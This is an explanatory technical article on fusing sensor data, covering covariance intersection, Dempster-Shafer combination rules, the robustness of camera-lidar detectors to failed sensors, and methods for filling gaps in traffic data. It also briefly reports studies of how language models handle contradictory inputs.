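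When two sources measure a single quantity and one is more precise, covariance intersection gets the smallest C by ignoring the other. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) warns of such outcomes. The method is more useful when the sources have different strengths. Suppose one radar locates a ship to within 1 metre east-west but 10 metres north-south, and a second radar does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a standard deviation of 1.4 metres in both directions. If the radars' errors were independent, a standard deviation of 1.0 metre would have been justified.

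That loss is the main objection to the method. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because it treats all sources as fully correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. One improvement, analysed in *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023), splits each error into a part that may be shared and a part known to be independent, and applies the cautious treatment only to the first. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2024), Ajgl and Straka regard the case of completely unknown correlation as mature and the various cases of partly known correlation as still open.

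Covariance intersection does not help when a source is wrong, because its guarantee holds only if each source's stated variance reflects its actual error. The combined estimate has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 5, so both original readings are still three standard deviations away, and one of them may be correct.

### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

The answer to many control-room questions is a category, such as free-flowing, slow or blocked traffic. Dempster-Shafer evidence theory combines evidence about such questions. Arthur Dempster began the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in 1976. *Sensor and data fusion for intelligent transportation systems* (Klein, 2019) lists it among the fusion methods already common in road traffic systems, along with Bayesian inference and the Kalman filter.

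Dempster-Shafer theory is distinctive because it lets a source support a set of answers without dividing its support among them. Each source's support, called mass, adds up to 1. Suppose a loop detector assigns 0.6 to "slow" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, meaning any of the three answers is possible. A camera in fog assigns 0.5 to "slow or blocked" and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers they have in common. "Slow" gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, "slow or blocked" gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.2 stays uncommitted.

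The theory then gives two numbers for each answer. Belief is the mass that directly supports the answer, and plausibility is all the mass that does not rule it out. "Slow" has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1. "Blocked" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4, so no evidence directly supports a blockage, but one is still possible. An ordinary probability would merge these two facts into one number.

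A traffic centre can use the same calculation to decide from loop detectors and toll records which of several travel-time bands a motorway is in. One method Klein covers for setting the masses is a confusion matrix, a table of how often each source's past reports matched the truth. Masses learned one winter can be misleading the next if, for example, more drivers have bought toll tags, because the tag data then describe a different share of the traffic.

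In 1984 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published a counterexample that has remained a problem for the theory. In traffic terms, suppose a camera gives 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "motorcycle", while a radar gives 0.99 to "lorry" and 0.01 to "motorcycle". Dempster's rule multiplies each camera value by each radar value. The sensors agree only on "motorcycle", whose product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other products pair contradictory answers and add up to 0.9999. The rule discards them and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1, which makes "motorcycle" certain even though both sensors gave it only 0.01.

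The combined speed of 65 km/h came about in the same way. In both cases, the method multiplies the evidence and then rescales it, which discards the information about how much the sources disagreed.

Shafer replied that the answer is right if the sources are perfectly reliable. The camera has ruled out a lorry and the radar has ruled out a car, so only a motorcycle is left, and Bayesian updating can lead to the same result. If the sources are not perfectly reliable, Shafer said, the user should first discount them by moving part of each source's mass to "uncommitted". Cohen (2013) calculated the effect in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, a paper that dates from the 1980s. Discounting the first source by 1% and the second by 2% gives masses of 0.66 for the first source's favourite, 0.32 for the second's, and 0.01 for the motorcycle, which had been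 certain without discounting.

This removes the absurdity, but Cohen thought the result was too sensitive to the discounts. When they are small, a difference of one percentage point can make one answer twice as credible as the other, and hardly anyone knows a sensor's reliability that exactly. With discounts of 29% and 30%, the two leading answers are almost equally credible, at 0.42 and 0.40. That seems more sensible, but Shafer's theory requires the user to set the discounts without looking at what the sources reported. Cohen argued that a sharp conflict between two supposedly reliable sources is a reason to doubt them, and proposed software that rechecks its assumptions when such a conflict occurs.

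Others object to discounting as a cure. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects it as an improvised repair after the trouble has arisen, and *DSmT* adds that two sources can conflict without being unreliable. Their preferred solution is a different rule for the conflicting mass. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* and *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compare several such rules on a version of Zadeh's example with 0.9 and 0.1. With the numbers used here, they give:

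| Rule | What it does with the conflicting 0.9999 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | Removes it and scales up the rest | Motorcycle 1 |
| Smets | Leaves it unassigned, since the truth may not be on the list | Motorcycle 0.0001, unassigned 0.9999 |
| Yager | Moves it to "any of the three" | Motorcycle 0.0001, any of the three 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | Moves each part to "one or the other" of the answers that clashed | Car or lorry 0.98, other pairs 0.02 |
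| Proportional redistribution | Returns it to the answers that clashed, according to their masses | Car and lorry about 0.5 each |

A sensible person would probably conclude "car or lorry". *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) acknowledges that Dempster's rule has a practical advantage, which is that its result does not depend on the order in which the sources arrive. With three or more sources, the order can change the result under Yager's rule or Dubois and Prade's, which is awkward for software that receives readings in a stream. Whichever rule a centre uses, it can calculate the conflicting mass before redistributing it, and a value of 0.9999 is a clear reason to have someone look at the camera picture.

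### Which object, and when?

The readings may also describe different objects. If a lorry is travelling at 50 km/h and a car in the next lane at 80 km/h, both readings are correct, but their average of 65 km/h is not the speed of either vehicle. Tracking software therefore has to decide which reading belongs to which object, a task called data association, before it can combine readings.

Suppose the software predicts one car at 100 metres and another at 110, and the radar detects objects at 108 and 118. The closest match is between the second car and the reading at 108, which are only 2 metres apart. If the software makes this match first, it is left with the first car and the reading at 118, which are 18 metres apart. If it compares complete pairings instead, it can match each car with the reading 8 metres ahead of it. With a standard deviation of 5 metres for each gap, the pairing with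 two 8-metre gaps is about 55 times as likely as the other.

Klein distinguishes two ways of matching sensor readings to vehicle tracks. Deterministic association matches each track with a single reading, which can swap two vehicles' identities. Probabilistic association uses every nearby reading to update a track, which can draw the tracks of two close vehicles together. Neither method can fully make up for missing readings, as with the merged radar echoes at LaGuardia.

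Readings that arrive late create a similar problem, because they describe a past state. The software can carry a late reading forward to the present and increase its variance to allow for its age. It can also go back to its estimate for the time of the measurement, insert the reading, and recalculate every estimate since. Both methods need a correct time stamp.

A position reading quickly becomes less useful as it ages. In *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion for Resilient Distributed Radar Sensing*, Eckrich, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) analysed a moving vehicle that receives data from fixed radars over a wireless link. If the software assumes that objects move at nearly constant velocity, the variance that delay adds to their position grows with the cube of the delay. If unpredictable changes of speed add 3 square metres of variance after two seconds, they add 24 after four seconds and 81 after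 six, which is a standard deviation of 9 metres. On a slow link, a radar can send coarse data promptly or detailed data late. Eckrich and colleagues calculated that a compromise between the two works best, though they tested this only in simulation.

### Why bias needs a reference

A constant error is harder to deal with than a random one. If one detector reads 50 km/h and another reads 80, the true speed could be 50 with the second reading 30 too high, 80 with the first reading 30 too low, or 65 with both off by 15. These explanations fit the readings equally well, even if the gap is 30 km/h every day for ten years.

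Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, give a general proof. They describe the reading of sensor j as

b = aⱼ·θ + cⱼ + noise

where θ is the true value, aⱼ is the sensor's scale error and cⱼ its constant error. Now replace θ with e·θ + f, for any f and any e other than zero. If aⱼ becomes aⱼ/e and cⱼ becomes cⱼ − aⱼ·f/e, the changes cancel out and every predicted reading stays the same. The data therefore cannot favour one version over the other, however many readings there are. When Aytin and colleagues trained a model without resolving this, its fit to the readings improved while its estimates of the true value got worse.

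Aytin and colleagues treat one sensor, the anchor, as free of bias (a = 1 and c = 0) and measure the others against it. A neural network then learns how each sensor's bias and scatter vary with conditions such as humidity, without using the true values. They tested the model on artificial data and on two sets of readings from cheap air-pollution sensors, one from Antwerp and one from sensors of the same type placed side by side. The table shows the typical size of the errors (root mean square) against reference values that were not used in training. The last row is an average of six runs.

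| Method | Artificial data | Antwerp | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a good anchor | 1.75 | 5.45 | 2.57 |
| Plain average | 5.02 | 7.21 | 2.60 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 3.35 | 8.38 | 2.76 |
| Kalman filter | 3.57 | 7.73 | 2.66 |
| Model with the worst anchor | 10.30 | 10.21 | 2.70 |

In Antwerp, inverse-variance weighting did worse than a plain average. This can happen because a sensor with little scatter gets a large weight even if it is consistently wrong. Where the sensors were alike and placed together, there was little bias to correct, and all the methods did about equally well. The choice of anchor mattered most where the sensors differed. On the artificial data, the worst anchor made the error nearly six times as large as the best one did, and in Antwerp the worst anchor made the model less accurate than a plain average. You cannot identify a good anchor from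 the sensor readings alone, so choosing one requires outside knowledge. These sensors measured pollution, but the proof applies equally to speed detectors.

Road operators sometimes have that outside knowledge. One of the methods in *Fusing heterogeneous and unreliable data from traffic sensors* (2010) corrects a map of estimated speeds using the measured travel times of individual vehicles. It works even if the original map is biased, including by the way many roadside detectors average speeds. A car that takes six minutes between two toll gates 8 kilometres apart has averaged 80 km/h, whatever the detectors along the way recorded, provided the driver did not stop.

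## What do trained fusion models do when a sensor fails or misleads?

An engineer who sets up a Kalman filter states how large each sensor's errors are. A neural network instead learns from examples how to combine its sensors, and what it learns is spread over millions of numbers that are hard to check. Such models are very accurate on data like their training data, but some lose nearly all their accuracy when one of two sensors goes missing, even if the other is working perfectly.

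Most tests of failing or misleading sensors concern self-driving cars that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Researchers call each kind of sensor data a modality. Camera images contain colour and texture but no direct measure of distance. Lidar points have precise positions, but few of them fall on small or distant objects.

### How a network merges camera and lidar data

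Like other fusion software, a network can merge raw data, features (the numbers it computes from the raw data on the way to its answer) or finished conclusions. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm* (Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues, 2025) calls these early, intermediate and late fusion. Late fusion merges the detections of separate detectors, one for each sensor. It needs little bandwidth and works with detectors from different manufacturers. But it can miss a pedestrian that a faint shape in an image and a few lidar points might together have revealed, because each detector may already have discarded its half of the evidence.

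BEVFusion, a well-known intermediate design, merges features in a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. One network computes features from the camera images and another computes features from the lidar points.
2. The software places both sets of features on the same top-down grid. Lidar points already have positions. A camera pixel gives only a direction, so the network has to estimate the distance.
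3. In each grid cell, the software joins the camera features and the lidar features into one longer list of numbers.
4. Further layers process neighbouring cells together, which can correct small misplacements caused by wrong distance estimates.
5. A final part of the network outputs a box for each object, with its class, position, size and a confidence score.

The usual measure of accuracy is mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a scene contains four cars. The detector's outputs, ranked by confidence, are a real car, a second real car, a false detection and a third real car. Precision is the share of detections so far that are real, so it is 1 at the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector never found the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average over the four cars is 0.69. Averaging such scores over all classes of object gives mAP, which runs from 0 to 1. (Benchmarks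 differ in the details, including how close a box must be to count as correct.)

### When one sensor is missing

Essl and colleagues tested three detectors on nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. They then removed all the data from one sensor. The table shows the mAP.

| Sensors available | BEVFusion | UniBEV | SB-BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.669 | 0.642 | 0.674 |
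| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.645 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.350 | 0.200 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost no objects. StreamPETR, a camera-only detector, scores 0.55 on the same recordings, so the images did not cause the failure.

The cause is the training, which adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Every example included clean lidar data. Lidar measures distance directly, so the later layers could depend on it for position and use the images mainly to refine the result, without increasing the errors in training. When the lidar data disappear, the later layers receive a pattern of features that never occurred in training. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on.

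Some fusion models fail completely without one particular sensor. TransFusion uses lidar to find candidate objects and then adds information from the camera images, so without lidar it has no candidates. In a comparison compiled in *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026), TransFusion's mAP fell from 0.669 to zero without lidar, but only to 0.616 when all six cameras were missing.

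### When the sensor is present but wrong

Software can easily detect that a sensor has stopped sending data, but a camera with a dirty lens or a lidar in heavy snow keeps producing data in the right format, and the network processes them as usual. To measure the effect, researchers add simulated damage to clean recordings. The KITTI-C benchmark has 20 types of damage at five levels of severity. Thai and colleagues used it to test the detector Focals Conv-F with and without a repair step they had designed. The scores are average precision for cars.

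| Simulated condition | Original detector | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.859 | 0.860 |
| Uniform lidar noise | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.800 | 0.824 |
| Fog | 0.451 | 0.603 |
| Rain | 0.420 | 0.622 |
| Snow | 0.346 | 0.547 |
| Distortion from moving objects | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| Average of all 20 types | 0.737 | 0.770 |

The average of 0.737 poorly predicts how this detector will perform on a particular day, because many types of damage hardly affect it, while simulated snow lowers its score by 60%. For an operator in a snowy region, the snow row is more useful than the average.

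Faulty sensor data can also harm a detector more than missing data. Thai and colleagues tested MoME, a detector designed to withstand sensor failures, on nuScenes. It scored 0.424 with no lidar data but 0.108 with simulated crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up pulses from other lidars. Published results for several other detectors show little loss from crosstalk, so the low score may be peculiar to MoME or to how the test simulated the fault. Even so, a detector that passes a test with a missing sensor may still fail with a faulty one.

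Sensors can also work properly but be misaligned. If a camera points one degree off its assumed direction, an object 50 metres away appears almost 0.9 metres to the side, about half the width of a car. Essl and colleagues tested misalignment with the MultiCorrupt benchmark and the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with the accuracy of details such as position, size and speed. Severe spatial misalignment lowered BEVFusion's score from 0.703 to 0.424, and severe misalignment in time lowered it to 0.468. SB-BEVFusion did little better, at 0.441 and 0.471. The same model scored 0.696 with lidar alone, so if the lidar positions were still correct, leaving out the cameras would have given a better score.

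### Does a poor second source harm late fusion?

Detection errors are hard to separate from merging errors when whole detectors are tested. Fadili and colleagues therefore started from the true boxes in the nuScenes validation recordings, about 145,000 objects, and added random errors to imitate two detectors. They then merged the two sets of boxes with a Kalman filter. Close to the sensor, the standard deviation of the position errors was 0.2 metres for the more accurate imitation detector and 1 metre for the noisier one, and both values grew with distance.

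The accurate source alone had an average position error of 0.72 metres. Merging two such sources reduced this to 0.51 metres, but merging the accurate source with the noisy one reduced it only to 0.67. These results are almost exactly what inverse-variance weighting predicts. However, adding the noisy source raised the average orientation error from 3.1 degrees to 4.4. Correct weighting should have given about 3.0 degrees, so the filter probably gave the noisy source too much weight when estimating orientation.

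Matching the boxes mattered as much as weighting them. An older method, which treats two boxes as the same object only if they overlap enough, left many duplicates when one source was noisy. Only 59% of its output boxes corresponded to a separate object, compared with 100% for the new method.

These conditions favoured late fusion because the added errors were unbiased and independent between the two sources, and every object had the right class. Fadili and colleagues also point out that merging cannot recover an object that every source missed. If two sources report the same non-existent object, the merged result will contain it too.

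### Three remedies and what they cost

The remedy that takes the fewest resources is to hide one type of sensor during training. Essl and colleagues gave SB-BEVFusion each training example three times: with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. They also changed step 3 of the merging process so that the model averages the two lists of features instead of joining them. The later layers then receive a list of the same length whether one sensor is working or both are. Essl and colleagues retrained only those layers, for three passes through the enlarged data, and the method adds no extra stage when the detector is in use. These changes raised the score from 0.564 to 0.645 with lidar alone and from 0.011 to 0.200 with cameras alone. UniBEV is still much better with cameras alone, and Essl and colleagues suspect that this is because of how it processes image features before placing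 them on the grid.

Hiding modalities helps much less when a sensor is damaged than when it is missing. Across five kinds of damage in MultiCorrupt, SB-BEVFusion kept an average of 76.8% of its score on clean data, compared with 74.9% for BEVFusion. SB-BEVFusion switches to a single sensor only when the other is absent, so it still uses a fogged camera.

A second remedy is to choose the sensor separately for each object. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) give a good reason for this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 objects each one found, counting a badly placed box as a miss. Both found 37.8%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%. For almost a third of the objects, then, only one detector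 placed a box accurately enough. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, so a single weight for each sensor cannot fit both classes.

Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, built a detector with a camera branch, a lidar branch and a combined branch. A router sends each possible object to one of the branches, based on the data around that object and on general conditions such as weather. During training, the researchers degraded one sensor at a time and trained the router to choose the other. SARFusion outscored BEVFusion by 0.692 to 0.541 in simulated fog and by 0.711 to 0.685 in clear conditions. Its advantage in snow was small, 0.648 to 0.628. RoboFusion, a competing detector that Zhao and colleagues left out of their comparison, scored 0.671 in snow according to the table by Thai and colleagues.

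Models with routing are harder to train. With three branches and no router, the score in clear conditions fell to 0.524. Training the branches and router together gave 0.657, because the router had to choose between branches that did not work yet. Zhao and colleagues solved this by training the branches first and the router last. Disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong, so the router also needs other evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests comparing each sensor's data with a prediction based on earlier data, much as a tracking filter does.

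Cao and colleagues tried a simpler version. They calculated from past detections how reliable each sensor tends to be at each distance, direction and density of lidar points, and used the resulting map to adjust the weights in four existing detectors. This took two to three hours on a graphics processor and raised mAP by at most 0.013, a small improvement. However, engineers can inspect the map before anyone drives the car, which they can't do with weights inside a network.

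The third remedy, the repair step in the KITTI-C table, suits a detector that is already in service. Thai and colleagues left the detector unchanged and inserted small networks just before it merges its features. They trained these networks on simulated damage to correct the features in whatever way most improved the final detections. The networks added about 0.1 million parameters to the detector's 47.5 million and raised processing time from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds per frame.

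Repair works only if some useful evidence is left. When Thai and colleagues added repair to MoME, the score without lidar fell from 0.424 to 0.421. The average score over 21 types of moderate damage improved by 0.010, but the score on clean data fell by 0.005. The large gains in fog and snow on KITTI-C were in simulated weather, and the repair networks were also trained on simulated damage.

For a new system, hiding modalities is the obvious first step, because it adds little overhead and every sensor will eventually stop working. Routing looks more promising for bad weather. None of these remedies is designed to warn that a sensor has degraded. The repair networks compute a number related to how much they rely on the original lidar features, but Thai and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated measure of the sensor's health.

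### Benchmarks compared with roads and ships

Ahmad, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion*, installed a lidar and a combined radar-camera unit at a bridge repair site in Lincoln, Nebraska. Much of their work went into problems that are already solved in benchmark datasets. They aligned the lidar by hand, shifting and rotating the recorded vehicle paths on a satellite image until the paths followed the road. They then aligned the radar-camera unit with the lidar, so any error in the lidar's alignment carried over, and comparing the two sensors would not reveal it.

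A test van with precise GPS provided an independent check on the two sensors. Both placed it in the correct lane, but the lidar's record ran about 200 milliseconds late, probably because the computer's clock was less accurate than the GPS clock. At the site's speed limit of 55 mph, a vehicle travels about 5 metres in that time, roughly its own length. The radar-camera unit produced only sparse readings, which a Kalman filter combined with the lidar's.

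MultiCorrupt includes position and timing errors, but a benchmark applies a known error for the length of a test, whereas a roadside clock error can persist for months if nobody looks for it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend regular recalibration because wind and vibration gradually move the sensors. They also warn against ignoring the manufacturer's recommended mounting height, since the detection software may have been trained on data recorded at that height. Their check covered one van at one site and did not measure performance in bad weather.

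At sea, bad weather often degrades several sensors at once. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, note that haze, rain and snow weaken both cameras and lidar, so neither is a dependable backup for the other. Radar works better in these conditions, but waves and heavy rain produce false echoes. Longer-wavelength radar is less affected by rain but worse at picking out small boats. Weather has little effect on transponder signals, but a crew can switch the transponder off or transmit false data.

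Researchers often simulate haze by mixing each pixel's brightness f with the brightness of the haze A:

g = f·t + A·(1 − t)

where t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose a dark hull has a brightness of 0.2, the sky behind it 0.8 and the haze 0.9. If only a tenth of the light gets through, the hull appears at 0.83 and the sky at 0.89, so the contrast falls from 0.60 to 0.06. The formula captures the loss of contrast well, but not spray on the lens or the rolling of the ship.

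There is also less data for training models for ships. Liu and colleagues describe fusing lidar and cameras on ships as relatively unexplored. MULTIAQUA, one of the few public maritime datasets with cameras, lidar and radar, has only 3,293 frames. The results from cars are therefore weak evidence about how a trained model would perform on a ship in fog.

*NavEYE* (2026) describes a shipboard system that avoids some of the risk by merging camera data late. The system first combines radar and transponder data into tracks. It then matches these with the ships a camera detector has found, choosing the set of pairs that agrees best in bearing and distance. If fog blinds the camera, the radar and transponder tracks remain. Liu and colleagues also say that the system chooses its fusion method based on which sources are available.

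### Language models with contradictory inputs

Some newer systems pass sensor data to a language model, the kind behind chatbots, and ask it what is happening. Most tests of contradictory inputs have a sensor contradict a written statement, not another sensor. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four models motion-sensor readings that indicated one activity, such as walking, and a user's statement that indicated another, such as sitting. The models chose the user's version in 88.8 to 100% of cases, though the sensor was right. The bias was weaker when the sensor data was in a form closer to ordinary language. The models were fairly small, and they could not flag the contradiction because they had to choose one of four answers.

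Giving models the option to decline to answer may not be enough to make them use it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) offered 13 models the answer "Can't be answered" when two written sources conflicted and nothing showed which was right. Most of the models still sided with one source in most cases.

A driving model's outputs can contradict each other. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examined ORION, a driving model that detects objects and answers questions about the scene in words. In a simulator, ORION's answers about hazards contradicted its object detection on 12.9% of the frames scored, and the answers were wrong in 84% of those disagreements. Commit2Drive therefore bases its driving decisions on the detected objects instead of the verbal answers.

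Stronger models can combine evidence accurately when they are told how reliable it is. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how often reports were right and how closely those from the same source were related. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability. Both models were then told to count each source only once, a common safeguard against double counting. They followed the instruction and ignored four useful reports, and their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The same instruction helped a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the reports from each source were copies. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, gained slightly from it even when the reports erred independently. Whether the safeguard helps depends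 on both the model and how closely the reports are related.

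## How are gaps in traffic data filled, and what does filling them hide?

Most forecasting models need a number for every detector at every time step, so software usually fills the gaps before the model runs. How well this works depends on which readings remain around the gap. If a transmission error loses a single reading, the readings just before and after it are a good guide. If one detector is down for days, its own recent readings are of little use, but neighbouring detectors may still help. If a power or communications failure takes out every detector in a district, those neighbours are lost too. *PAST* (2025) distinguishes these three patterns. Roads that have never had a detector are harder still, because they have no past readings.

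Gaps in traffic data are common. Utah's transportation department screened a week of data from 61 sensors on Interstate 15 and found 10.5% of it missing, according to the National Academies' *Data Fusion of Probe and Point Sensor Data* (2024). In central Madrid, only 2,371 of 26,166 road segments have a detector.

### When readings go missing for a reason

Suppose a detector stands in a dip in the road that sometimes floods. Traffic averages 60 mph on 90 dry mornings and 20 mph on 10 flooded ones, so the true average is 56 mph. The detector fails on eight of the flooded mornings. The remaining 92 readings average about 59 mph, and filling the gaps with that average records 59 mph for eight mornings when traffic was moving at about 20 mph.

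A record of which mornings flooded would help a great deal. The software could then fill the eight gaps with 20 mph, the average of the two flooded mornings it does have, and the overall average would return to 56. Statisticians call such data missing at random. The name is confusing, because it means only that the chance of a gap depends on recorded information and not on the missing values themselves:

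P(m | x_obs, x_mis) = P(m | x_obs)

Here m shows which values are missing, x_obs is the observed values and x_mis is the missing ones. If the detector survived those two mornings because the water was shallow and traffic was moving faster than in a deep flood, the chance of a gap would depend on the missing speed even after accounting for the flood record. The data would then be missing not at random, and the recorded data alone cannot show how large the resulting bias is.

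Many gaps have some pattern. *Scalable Low-Rank Tensor Learning for Spatiotemporal Traffic Data Imputation* (2020) used a set of London speed data in which up to 73% of the values were missing, mostly at night. Software can account for the time of day, because it is known, but a plain average of the remaining values mainly describes daytime traffic.

Sunesh, Ma and Nilol (2026), in *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data*, tested whether traffic conditions help predict detector outages, using a year of readings from 147 loop detectors in Seattle. They predicted which detectors would have missing readings five minutes later and scored the predictions from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Predictions based on simple features of the observed data scored 0.685. Those based on an estimate of the underlying traffic state, from a model much like a Kalman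 filter, scored 0.784. Traffic conditions therefore seem to help predict outages. This doesn't show that traffic causes them, since the model had no data on weather or maintenance, either of which could affect both.

### Ways to fill a gap

The simplest methods repeat the last reading, draw a straight line across the gap, or use the historical average for that time and day of the week. Historical averages miss unexpected congestion, as with the commercial speed feed near Nashville.

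Matrix completion fills gaps using patterns that detectors share. If detector A counts 100, 200 and 150 vehicles at seven, eight and nine o'clock, and detector B counts 50 at seven and 75 at nine, B's missing count at eight is probably 100. The method does this for a large table with a row for each detector and a column for each time, and assumes that a few shared patterns explain most of the table. Tensor completion adds a third dimension, such as the day. Some versions, such as the one in *A Spatio-Temporal Online Robust Tensor Recovery Approach for Streaming Traffic Data Imputation* (2025), update as data arrive and allow for readings that are present but badly wrong.

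A recurrent neural network processes the readings in order and keeps a running summary of them. One well-known design, GRU-D, also uses the time since each detector's last reading and learns how quickly to discount old values. A graph network passes information between related detectors, so a queue downstream can affect the estimate upstream.

Generative models can produce several plausible fillings for the same gap. A diffusion model, for example, starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into values that fit the surrounding readings. Different starting numbers give different fillings, and *FastSTI* (2024) generates 100 fillings to approximate the range of possible values.

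Sunesh and colleagues compared many of these methods by hiding 300 stretches of real Seattle readings, averaging a little over an hour each, and checking the filled-in values against the hidden ones. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) calls deleting known values a common and rigorous way to test imputation. The errors below are in mph, and the root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large mistakes.

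| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last reading | 7.36 | 3.79 |
| GP-VAE (generative) | 5.47 | 3.44 |
| Straight line | 4.97 | 2.91 |
| GRU-D (recurrent) | 4.87 | 3.07 |
| StemGNN (graph) | 4.44 | 2.90 |
| Kalman-type model | 4.26 | 2.91 |
| SAITS (attention network) | 4.24 | 2.61 |
| Kalman-type model that treats gaps as evidence | 4.18 | 2.84 |
| TimesNet (general time-series network) | 4.13 | 2.67 |

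The straight line does surprisingly well, matching the Kalman-type model's average error. Its weakness is therefore occasional large mistakes, probably when a queue forms or clears inside the gap. TimesNet's lead over the second-placed model is small enough to be chance, even though TimesNet has 37.6 million parameters and the other model stores fewer than 29,000 numbers.

Treating gaps as evidence about traffic reduced the Kalman-type model's error by only 0.09 mph. When Sunesh and colleagues then used Los Angeles data and made the simulated outages depend on traffic, the change cut the error of forecasts 30 minutes after an outage from 5.11 to 4.79 mph. It also roughly doubles training time, so an agency would need some reason to think its detectors fail because of traffic before adopting it.

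These scores are probably better than a control room would get during an outage, when readings from after the gap are not yet available. Straight-line interpolation needs the first of those readings, and the Kalman-type models used later ones too. Sunesh and colleagues also hid one detector's readings at a time, so its neighbours were generally still working. *Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026) covers a harder case, in which all the detectors on a corridor in the San Francisco Bay Area fail together. Its method draws on detectors elsewhere that tend to behave similarly. When it filled a gap with congestion (a speed below 45 mph), it was right 73 to 82% of the time, depending on the corridor, but this figure does not count the congestion it missed.

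### How one filled value narrows a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts the speed at a junction from the reading of one detector upstream:

forecast = 10 + 0.8 × upstream speed

When the upstream speed is measured, the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of 4 mph. One morning the detector is down, and the software fills in the historical average of 50 mph. The model forecasts 50 mph with a 95% range of 42 to 58 mph (two standard deviations either side), the same range it would give if the detector had measured 50 mph.

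On five similar mornings, however, the upstream speed was 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 mph. If those mornings are representative, the range of 42 to 58 will contain the true speed only about 70% of the time.

Multiple imputation repairs this by running the forecast once for each plausible filling. The five forecasts are 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 mph. Their average is still 50, but they have a variance of their own, which is (64 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 64) / 4 = 40. Rubin's rule, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combines the two sources of uncertainty:

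total variance = W + (1 + 1/B) × V

W is the forecast's usual variance, here 4² = 16. V is the variance between the forecasts, and B is the number of fillings. The factor 1 + 1/B corrects for using only a few fillings. The total is 16 + 1.2 × 40 = 64, so the standard deviation is 8 mph and the range becomes 34 to 66. The best estimate hasn't changed, but the operator can now see that free-flowing traffic and a serious slowdown are both possible.

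Pashmchi, Benoit and Kanagawa (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data*, compared filling gaps once with filling them several times, using solar power data in which about 30% of the output values were missing in blocks of several weeks. They filled each gap with outputs recorded under similar sunlight. Because the training data had gaps too, they trained a separate model on each filled version. Forecast ranges based on a single filled version were too narrow. Using several versions improved their calibration and left accuracy about the same. The same calculation can be applied to traffic data, but the size of the benefit may differ because sunlight is an unusually good guide to solar output.

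A simpler fix is to add a missingness flag, an extra input that is 1 when a value is filled and 0 when it is measured. If the model also outputs its own standard deviation, it can learn from past gaps to give a wider range when the flag is 1. In the example, it would learn to output a standard deviation of about 7.5 mph for filled inputs. A flag can also help when the cause of a gap affects traffic. If floods disable the upstream detector but not the one at the junction, the model can learn that traffic at the junction is slow when the upstream detector is down.

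Both repairs depend on suitable past data. Multiple imputation would still give a narrow, wrong range during a flood if all the filled-in values came from dry mornings, and a flag is of little use if the training data contained only random dropouts.

### Zeros that mean "no data"

Some systems record a missing reading as zero. A vehicle count of zero is at least plausible, since the road may be empty, but a speed of zero looks like stopped traffic.

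Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, using data from PeMS, California's archive of freeway detector readings. They note that communication failures can appear as false zeros in datasets drawn from the archive. PeMS's operators have long had to deal with faulty detectors. Bickel, Chen and colleagues (2008) described a stream of 2 gigabytes a day "of wildly varying quality" in *Measuring Traffic*.

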